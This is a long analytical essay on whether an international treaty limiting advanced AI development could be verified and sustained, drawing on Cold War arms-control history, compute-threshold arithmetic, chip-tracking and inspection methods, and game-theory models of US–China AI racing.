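The rocket case is the most relevant to the argument about visible threats. In 1964, less than two years after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles. American intelligence already knew where the main Soviet space facilities were. But the Soviet Union launched its satellites with the same boosters that carried its warheads, and from the same sites. To check a freeze, the Americans wanted to inspect both the missile and space programmes. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

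Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket became less alike. The armed forces began putting missiles in hardened underground silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack. Space agencies wanted to lift heavier loads, so they built larger rockets and kept using liquid fuel and launching from well-known sites above ground. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell Soviet missiles from space launchers. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits in 1972 and again in 1979.

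By the 1970s, each side could expect to notice if the other broke an agreement, although neither had changed its rockets to help arms control. Nuclear weapons had not become more frightening, and memories of the Cuban missile crisis were fresher in 1964 than in 1972.

Accounts differ on why. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe say that the rockets became easier to tell apart independently of any improvement in the satellites. Vaynman co-wrote both papers, and the explanations are compatible, since a satellite photograph helps only if the analyst can recognise what is in it. Soviet parity would also have made a freeze more attractive by 1972, even if the rockets had been no easier to tell apart. We can't tell from one pair of negotiations how much each change mattered.

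### Satellites that could be weapons

The talks on anti-satellite weapons are a better test, because the same two governments were reaching agreements on missiles during the same years.

Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence had little trouble telling them apart. This became harder in the 1970s, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces were coming to depend on satellites for navigation, intelligence and targeting, and by the 1980s commercial satellites were serving industries such as shipping and surveying. These changes moved space technology from the best group for arms control in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme to the worst.

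In 1978 the Carter administration began seeking a ban on anti-satellite weapons that both sides could verify. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle, which they feared could attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as a civilian vehicle and refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that it wasn't a weapon. In June 1979 the two countries signed the second SALT agreement on missiles, but their satellite talks were making no progress and had stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

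Another attempt failed in 1981 and 1982. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration explained that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because so many systems built for other purposes could attack a satellite. It wrote that inspections might help but could also expose sensitive information about American satellites. The last round ran from 1987 to 1989. American officials insisted that a ban would need on-site inspections but were unwilling to accept the risks. Meanwhile, they agreed to inspections for intermediate-range missiles.

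Verification may not have been the only obstacle. The Reagan administration wanted to build missile defences in space and tested its own anti-satellite missile in 1985, so it had something to lose from a ban. But Carter wanted an agreement and ran into the same problem with verification. The two governments clearly feared each other and had an interest in ending this competition, yet in three attempts they couldn't find an inspection system that both would accept.

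### How AI compares with nuclear technology

Vaynman and Volpe's theory rests on six attributes, four for distinguishability and two for integration. The table applies them to nuclear technology and AI.

| Attribute | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signs | Specialised plants, radioactive material | Large data centres for training; the finished model is a set of files |
| Production | The same plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material | The same chips, data and methods serve both purposes |
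| Deployment | Mostly isolated, guarded sites | Offices, phones, factories and weapons |
| Speed of conversion | Fast once a state has enough material | Possibly hours, by retraining a model |
| Range of uses | Mainly electricity and deterrence | Much of the economy and many military tasks |
| Cost of another use | High | Low once someone has trained the model |

Peaceful and military nuclear programmes aren't easy to tell apart either. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says there are hard lines between them, because only a bomb-maker needs to enrich uranium to weapons grade or extract plutonium from spent fuel. This is too simple, because France extracts plutonium to make fuel for its power stations, and an enrichment plant built for reactor fuel can go on to make material for a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1963 American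 intelligence estimate that a plutonium weapons programme is at first "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

Governments accepted nuclear inspections mainly because nuclear technology was isolated from other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal their country's nuclear technology. But they raised no fears about secrets outside the nuclear industry, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

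AI inspectors might see far more. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspectors checking an advanced model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. This access could reveal both military weaknesses and a company's most valuable secrets. The two therefore place AI in the dead zone and reject the idea of an IAEA for AI.

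Vaynman and Volpe are extrapolating, however, because AI isn't among the 24 technologies they studied. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, along with components, support systems and manufacturing methods. Most of these would have counted as widely used and hard to distinguish, and no international agreement limits any of them. They say that including them would have made the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is, because states had little to gain from limiting such technologies. Nobody feared that electricity would escape its makers' control, so the lack of a treaty on it is also weak evidence of whether governments would accept one on superintelligence.

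### Limits on behaviour and on weapons

In their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could restrict what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other states would need to observe only the effects of an action, which avoids many of the problems with inspections. Klyman and Piliero also favour this approach. They point to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet ships stopped some dangerous manoeuvres although neither navy gave up any ships. They also cite a 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and propose a similar pledge to limit AI in influence operations. But, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, a state can respond to a violation of such rules only after the damage is done. That would be too late if a superintelligence had escaped control.

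Their 2025 chapter proposes making military AI recognisable. The leading states and companies would form a cartel and agree, for example, that AI in weapons must carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or explain its decisions in a form people can check. They would share advanced military AI only with states that followed the same rules.

Policy decisions can make weapons much easier to identify, as the decision to put missiles in silos did. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make weapons harder to recognise unless rules prevent it. Crew quarters help distinguish a warship, for example, but an AI-controlled cargo ship could carry missiles and look like any other merchant vessel.

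This might keep some arms control possible for conventional weapons, but it would do little to prevent superintelligence, because a watermark on a missile's guidance system doesn't stop a company from training a more powerful model for its customers. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that no state could use an early lead in AGI to eliminate its rivals. If one could, they say, the temptation to cheat might be too great for any agreement to work. People who want to ban superintelligence often fear such a lead.

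### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives three reasons for abandoning the comparison with nuclear weapons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also has no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium, scarce materials that suppliers can withhold. Finally, even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

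They recognise that a few companies control the production of advanced chips but expect this to be temporary, because smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. They would rather improve existing institutions and develop common standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for aircraft. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, similarly calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap.

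Klyman and Piliero also think the differences outweigh the similarities, but they disagree with Horowitz and Kahn about inputs. They think AI depends on advanced chips much as nuclear technology depends on uranium or plutonium, and that governments can use this dependence. They worry more about what happens after training, because people can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards, and copies of it are much harder to notice than shipments of reactors and centrifuges. Like the sceptics, they see nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they hope policymakers won't need a similar catastrophe to act on AI.

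The nuclear analogy also has defenders. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and finds that many don't depend on the technologies being alike. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what to avoid from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and cite the bold early proposals to argue that governments can at least discuss radical ideas. Discovering that an IAEA for AI wouldn't work is also a useful lesson. Hatz makes a good case for studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that a nuclear-style treaty on AI would succeed.

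Some of the works Hatz reviews make a stronger claim. Mauricio Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear agreements, argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable if governments concentrated on chips and prepared the methods and institutions in advance. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It argues that tracking one scarce resource, whether fissile material or chips, addresses most of the risk, so governments could stop the race whenever they chose. But Hatz also reports two important limits to the comparison. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and nuclear technology has no equivalent of a trained model that has been released for others to copy.

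Much of this dispute comes from the two sides having different treaties in mind. Horowitz and Kahn mostly argue against attempts to stop AI from spreading. They concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make its value more like that of a bomb, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. A treaty against superintelligence would have to stop a small number of very large projects, but it wouldn't need to restrict access to ordinary AI.

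### Is large-scale training easier to distinguish?

It may be a mistake to give all of AI one rating for distinguishability, or how easily one can tell military uses from civilian ones, because the technology changes a lot between the data centre and the user. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI, examines distinguishability at four points: a model's inputs, the abilities it gains from training, the products people build with it, and how they deploy those products. Hickey finds dual-use problems at all four. A model that helps doctors make diagnoses could help military medics decide whom to treat first, and a customer-service model could analyse intelligence. Compute looks like the most promising place to tell uses apart, but a computer that models the climate can also simulate a war.

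A treaty could avoid that last difficulty by ignoring purpose, as the MIRI draft does for training runs. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility from between the world wars, when governments couldn't agree on limits for tanks and other military vehicles because car factories could make them. In principle, governments could have banned all motor vehicles. Spies could easily have spotted violations, but everyone would have had to do without cars and lorries.

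In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a less demanding agreement, in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor them. He thinks training is reasonable to monitor for now, because a large run needs so much hardware and power that outsiders may notice it before the model is finished. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, very large training projects may therefore be closer to warships than to cyber weapons. States have often managed to limit technologies like warships, usually without letting inspectors see much.

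A warship is easy to recognise, but a data centre that is training a new model can look much like one that is running old models for customers. Daley writes that to tell them apart, a monitor might want to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. This information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites support its armed forces, and how a leading company runs its most valuable process. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because AI tools that make it easier to find violations in the data also make it easier to find secrets there. A government may therefore give less data to a monitor with better tools, which leaves the monitor with more doubts about compliance and leads it to ask for more access.

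Daley proposes monitoring that reveals only whether a state is complying and lets that state check what information leaves the site. The missile sensor of the 1980s worked in a similar way for a much simpler task. No one yet knows whether such monitoring can work for AI against a determined government.

A treaty that sets a lower limit on chip clusters is more cautious about superintelligence, but it has to inspect more of the ordinary economy. If it covered only clusters of 100,000 chips or more, inspectors would have few places to visit. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100 chips, they would have to visit many ordinary businesses and laboratories.

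## Could violations of an AI development treaty be detected?

Other governments would probably notice a very large forbidden training project, but they might well miss a small one, and the strictest proposed limits are so low that a small project could break them. A treaty with such a limit would be harder to check than the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the 1987 treaty was the first under which the superpowers used extensive on-site inspections.

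### What inspectors counted under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the totals at 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles. Each government declared how many it had and where they were. Inspectors from the other side visited the sites to check the figures, watched the missiles being destroyed, and confirmed that bases had stopped handling them. They could also return at short notice. In the first three years, 129 American inspection teams and 64 escort teams took part in the destruction work alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

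Each side also watched one of the other's factories. According to FAS, from July 1988 up to 30 American inspectors lived outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and checked the vehicles that came out, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Inspectors also had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

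The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the last missiles banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in May 1991, but inspections continued until 2001. According to American intelligence, in the late 2000s, after inspections had ended, Russia began flight-testing the missile that later brought down the treaty.

Like these missiles, AI chips come from a few factories, and inspectors could count them. But an SS-20 was illegal wherever it was, whereas the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that no such measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. A limit on compute partly avoids this difficulty, because inspectors need to know only how much computation a project has used.

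### How many chips would it take to break the limit?

The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip can perform at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they average 50% of that speed, as Scher and colleagues do when they estimate training costs. Each chip then performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which comes to 2.56 × 10²¹ in a 30-day month and 3.12 × 10²² in a year. The number of chips needed to reach the limit is therefore:

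In one month: 10²⁴ ÷ (2.56 × 10²¹) ≈ 390 chips

In one year: 10²⁴ ÷ (3.12 × 10²²) ≈ 32 chips

Other proposals set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of these name a limit, and the highest is 10²⁷ FLOP. The same assumptions give these figures:

| Limit on a training run | Chips to reach it in a month | Chips to reach it in a year |
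|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 390 | 32 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | 320 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 390,000 | 32,000 |

At 2025 prices, 32 H100s cost about $1 million and would fit in four ordinary AI servers. A cluster of 32,000 would need about 32 megawatts of power and be much easier to find. However, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP allows fifty times as much computation as was used to train GPT-4. Negotiators would have to choose between a cautious limit and one whose violations they could easily detect.

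### Finding the chips

Satellite images are good at revealing large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main clue, and at smaller sites it looks like the equipment on a hospital or supermarket. Electricity records are also worse at revealing small sites. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. However, governments already own satellites and can use them without a rival's permission.

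Sales records cover more of the world's chips but don't necessarily show where they are. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as H100s and in one place, which is very unlikely, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in 12 days.

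New chips are easier to track than existing ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey published by MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced chips. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre, though they would also learn each manufacturer's output and customers. No international register of this kind exists. If one worked well, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

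A hidden data centre would still be difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other governments couldn't rule out that one was hiding a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal. They acknowledge that their figure for what satellites can detect comes from a single study using public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to do considerably better.

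### Checking what the chips are doing

Training a new model and running an existing one use the same basic arithmetic, so Scher and Thiergart suggest using records to tell them apart. A data centre's operator would record what its chips do, inspectors would verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator would then show that the unverified time is too short for a forbidden training run.

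Enforcing a low limit on compute would require very accurate records of how chips are used. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month with 4% of its chips' time.

The survey goes through dozens of methods and estimates how long each would take to develop. These are some of the main ones:

| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | Time to develop, as of late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
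| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips are still there | The site's size and layout | Under 1 to 2 years |
| Chips reply to signals from servers around the world | Each chip's rough location | Little else | 2 to 4 years |
| Slow connections between small groups of chips | The groups can't efficiently train a large model together | Very little; inspectors need no access to code | Under 1 year |
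| Comparison of power use with an approved pattern | The chips are probably doing approved work | Code, while inspectors record the pattern | Under 2 years |
| Repeating samples of the declared work | The declared work really happened | Code, data and model weights, to a jointly trusted data centre | 1 to 5 years |
| A secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is computing | Possibly everything, if the processor is insecure | 2 to 5 years |
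| Inspectors read the code | What the chips are for | Nearly everything | No new technology needed |
| Operators switch the chips off | The chips are computing nothing | Very little, but useful work stops | Under 1 year |

Scher and Thiergart particularly favor limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate with each other. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a much smaller group, perhaps 128, can answer customers' questions by itself. A treaty could therefore allow fast connections within each group but only slow ones to anything outside it. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. However, the restriction might slow permitted services that handle images or video, and it would be less effective if new training methods needed less communication.

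Inspectors could learn much more by repeating samples of the work. The operator would hand over its code, data and saved copies of the partly trained model, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training at a second data centre to check whether the results matched. This data centre could be much smaller than the operator's. But the United States and China would both have to trust it with some of the AI industry's most valuable secrets, and nobody has yet built one that both would trust.

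The survey's most useful finding is that giving inspectors more access can make up for missing verification technology. A government that can't wait for secure processors could let foreign inspectors read its companies' code. It would probably be very reluctant to, for the same reasons Coe and Vaynman say arms control is rare, so the obstacles to verification are political as well as technical.

### The six layers

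*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could combine such methods, and divides the job into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that known chips did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. A cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so excellent monitoring of known data centres is of little use if hidden ones are easy to build.

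They propose six layers of verification. Each would cover all four tasks, so that if one layer failed the others might still catch a violation.

1. **Security features in the chips.** A chip would run only approved system software and would sign a record of its work. This offers the most detailed view of what the chip did, and encryption could keep the details from the inspectors while telling them whether the work complied. Nvidia and other companies have begun building such features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a trial of confidential safety tests. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar protections on other hardware. Replacing four million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion.

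2. **Network taps.** Devices would copy some of the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work. Anyone who gained control of a tap might be able to steal that data. Engineers could add simple taps to existing data centres, but the most thorough kind would require them to redesign hardware next to the chips.

3. **Power and other physical sensors.** Meters would measure electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and analysts would check whether the declared work explained the readings. They would also repeat samples of the work. The readings reveal less than a network tap does, but they are imprecise, so a small undeclared job could go unnoticed. Suitable meters may already exist, but nobody has fully worked out how to analyse the results.

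4. **Whistleblower programmes.** Employees would see some of what their employer had declared and could privately tell inspectors if it was false. Governments could start these programmes now. To protect other secrets, they could restrict reports to agreed subjects.

5. **Interviews.** Inspectors would question employees and look for inconsistencies. This is also possible now, and agreed limits on the questions could again protect secrets. How well it works depends on how well people lie.

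6. **National intelligence.** Governments already use spies, intercepted communications and hacking to learn about each other's AI projects. They don't need the other side's cooperation, but they may learn much more than whether it is complying, and they often can't show their evidence to anyone else.

The last three layers rely on secrets being hard to keep in a large group. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. A secret project could use fewer, more carefully chosen people, especially now that AI does so much of the engineering. But it would still need people to build and maintain its data centres, any of whom might reveal it.

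Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to deal with every technical problem they identified. They conclude that governments could eventually verify rules on large AI projects with confidence, meaning projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but only after substantial research and testing. On the assumptions used above, even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI limit. Their conclusion therefore supports a treaty with a high limit much more than it supports MIRI's.

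### Better algorithms and dispersed computing

A limit that is easy to monitor today may not stay that way. If researchers keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train now will take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. The training site would shrink from one that satellites can recognise to one that looks like any other building. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

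Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improve. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes giving an international agency this power in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). This would keep dangerous training illegal, but inspectors would have to find smaller violations after each reduction. The MIRI draft would ban some research to slow these improvements. It's hard to verify what people are thinking about, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

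Baker and colleagues doubt that any government can hold back a particular level of ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. That is a reasonable aim for threats like AI-assisted hacking, where companies can use the extra time to fix their software. It's less reassuring if the danger is a superintelligence, against which Scher and colleagues don't expect defences to be enough.

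Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so a forbidden project might not need a single conspicuous building. That would make satellites less useful for detecting it. But spreading the chips out doesn't reduce the number needed, and inspectors who had tracked them from the factory would still know that some were missing. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres.

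A training limit also misses some progress. Daley notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can gain new abilities without a new training run when their owners let them compute for longer.

### Would several years of engineering close the gaps?

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed to do so very soon, provided they wanted to badly enough. They say most of the methods they surveyed need years of development, but cruder methods, such as resident inspectors, are available in the meantime.

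Progress since then has been modest. One of the more promising results is *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes logging all traffic in and out of a data centre. Inspectors would keep a short digital fingerprint of the traffic, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprint. This could provide good evidence about a known data centre, but the paper explicitly leaves hidden ones aside. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that solutions for monitored sites were still unfinished.

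They are nevertheless fairly optimistic about those sites, because inspectors who were still unsure could insist that the operator cut the power. They are pessimistic about small hidden sites, and don't know whether better technology could detect them or whether some are too small to find.

Engineering will probably help most where inspectors already have access. It can't recover sales records that nobody kept, and the number of chips to account for is growing. Governments that expect to want a treaty later should therefore start registering chips now, even if they can't yet check what the chips are doing. With good access, they could probably enforce a limit near 10²⁷ FLOP using existing methods. I am much less confident that they could enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the search for existing chips went extremely well.

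### How much certainty is enough?

In an August 2026 analysis for War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, Daley argues that better instruments won't settle how much doubt a government should accept. He cites the 1963 dispute over how many inspections a full nuclear test ban would need. Each side's figure was a political judgement about how much risk of cheating to tolerate, and neither came from a seismologist.

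American opponents of a complete nuclear test ban emphasized a technique for muffling underground explosions. The technique was real but would have been difficult to use, and supporters of the ban stressed that difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Scientific evidence couldn't settle which side had the right standard for verification. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, where some objections will expose real defects and others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". If critics at home keep demanding more certainty, negotiators will have to ask for more intrusive monitoring, which will make the other side more worried about spying.

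Daley suggests that American and Chinese experts test monitoring systems together before their governments commit to negotiating positions. They would first agree on the kinds of cheating to consider, then measure what each system detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It developed and tested ideas for monitoring nuclear explosions that negotiators later used in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

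Inspectors also need to detect violations quickly. If they discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, they are too late to prevent the violation. A month-long run could begin and end between two of the chip declarations that the MIRI draft requires every 90 days, so inspectors would have to monitor the chips continuously as well.

Daley assumes, but doesn't claim, that Washington and Beijing each want warning of what the other is doing. "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," he writes, and a country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to let anyone monitor it. By 1987 the American and Soviet governments had both decided they would be better off without their intermediate-range missiles, and the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna only helped them trust each other to give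 them up. Good monitoring could do the same for two governments that would each stop if the other did.

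## Would states gain by joining and complying?

Many people think the United States and China would each race for superintelligence whatever the other did, even if the other stopped, because the winner would gain so much. A simple game-theory model shows when this would be true.

### A game for two states

Two states each decide whether to race or to hold back under an agreement.

- If both hold back, each gets *R*, the value of peace, existing AI and slower progress.
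- If one races alone, it gains *V* and the other gets 0. With probability *q* the project ends in a catastrophe, such as a loss of control, which costs each state *L*.
- If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so it expects *V*/2. The probability of a catastrophe is *p*.

Setting *p* above *q* makes sense, since a state with a rival close behind has less time to be careful. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

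Racing against a state that holds back pays only if *V* − *qL* is more than *R*, which means

*q* < (*V* − *R*)/*L*

If *V* is 100, *R* is 60 and *L* is 400, a state does better by racing alone only if the risk is below 10%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The table gives one state's payoffs at two levels of risk.

| Outcome | Low risk (*q* = 5%, *p* = 10%) | High risk (*q* = 20%, *p* = 25%) |
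|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 80 | 20 |
| Both race | 10 | −50 |
| It holds back while the other races | −20 | −80 |

At low risk this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 80 instead of 60 if the other holds back and 10 instead of −20 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 10 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back. A promise to hold back won't survive unless something else changes the payoffs.

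At high risk it is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either may wander off after a hare. Now a state does best to hold back if its rival does (60 against 20), and to race if its rival races (−50 against −80). Mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing, and each state needs assurance about the other. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *r*, it should hold back when

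60*r* − 80(1 − *r*) ≥ 20*r* − 50(1 − *r*)

This is about 43%. Just above the threshold, a state needs much more confidence. It needs 79% when *q* is 12% and *p* is 17%.

If racing together is much more dangerous than racing alone, a state doesn't even need assurance that its rival will hold back. With *q* at 20% and *p* at 35%, it does better by holding back while its rival races (−80) than by racing too (−90).

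None of this requires anyone to have seen a disaster, only to believe that the risk is above the threshold.

### When the two states believe different numbers

Suppose one government believes the low-risk figures and the other believes the high-risk ones. The sceptical government races whatever the other does. The worried one expects this and races too, because it would get −50 by racing and −80 by holding back. A single sceptic is therefore enough to start a race that both governments would rather avoid.

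The same thing can happen when both governments are worried. If each privately believes the high-risk figures but thinks the other believes the low ones, each expects the other to race. Governments therefore need to know each other's estimates, and joint research on the dangers might help as much as inspections.

Disagreement also makes a trade possible. The sceptic gets 80 from racing alone and 60 from mutual restraint, so it loses only 20 by holding back. If the worried government offered it 25 for verified restraint, the sceptic would get 85 and the worried government would be left with 35, far better than −50. The worried government could offer money, technology or access to chips, and the sceptic wouldn't have to change its mind about the danger.

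### Which game do researchers think it is?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, uses a similar game in which a mutual pause is worth nothing. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk of catastrophe reaches 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. The threshold in this game doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be.

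That is also true of the game above, since the loser's payoff doesn't appear in the formula for *q*. But a worse defeat makes assurance harder. If the loser's payoff is −40 instead of 0, the confidence a state needs in the high-risk case rises from 43% to about 56%.

A reader of the post raised a different problem. People, rather than states, make these decisions, and a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may think the risk is worth taking even if it isn't for the country as a whole. The author replied that most government officials don't yet think about life extension, though heads of AI companies might.

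Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational and care most about survival. An advantage that large would require a very sudden jump in ability, because otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene. But a sudden jump would leave engineers the least time to learn to control the system. So people who think *V* is enormous have reason to think *q* is high too.

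They describe two other dangers of racing. If foreign spies can get into an American project, China can copy it and erase the American lead, and if they can't, China may attack it. A successful project would also give a few people overwhelming power inside their own country, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory might therefore fail to protect American democracy, which is one of the usual reasons for wanting to win.

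Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two payoffs, which would make cooperation best in every case, but their text makes the intended order clear.) With these numbers, a state does better by cooperating if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above about 11%, so even poor verification would be enough. The result depends on the payoff they assume for mutual cooperation, and their figures are as made up as the ones above.

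Another of their examples shows that verification has to make stopping less risky than going ahead. An American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it is about to build. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, it should stop.

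Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave the answer open. In their RAND model, two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and speeding up at the expense of safety. The winner gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either speeds up. A country that goes at the normal pace has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating one that speeds up. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

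(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 30%, the left side is 12, so any expected cost above 12 makes cooperation stable. Sharing AI's benefits would raise *B* and make stable cooperation easier to achieve. However, the model assumes that somebody always builds AGI, so it is more relevant to an agreement to develop AGI carefully than to a ban.

They also consider repeated choices. Rivals who expect to meet many times can often sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later. But AGI would end the game, so the threat of later retaliation would do little to deter a government that expects to win in the current round. Cooperation is easiest while AGI still seems some way off and careful development brings good returns in the meantime. If governments wait until AGI looks close, they may find it harder to trust each other. In another RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies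 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks that accumulate during a race could create conditions for cooperation.

### Which state is most tempted to cut corners?

The two states in the game above are identical, but real rivals seldom are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an unequal race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

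If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, they all settle on

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or on complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether, because winning is no longer worth the danger.

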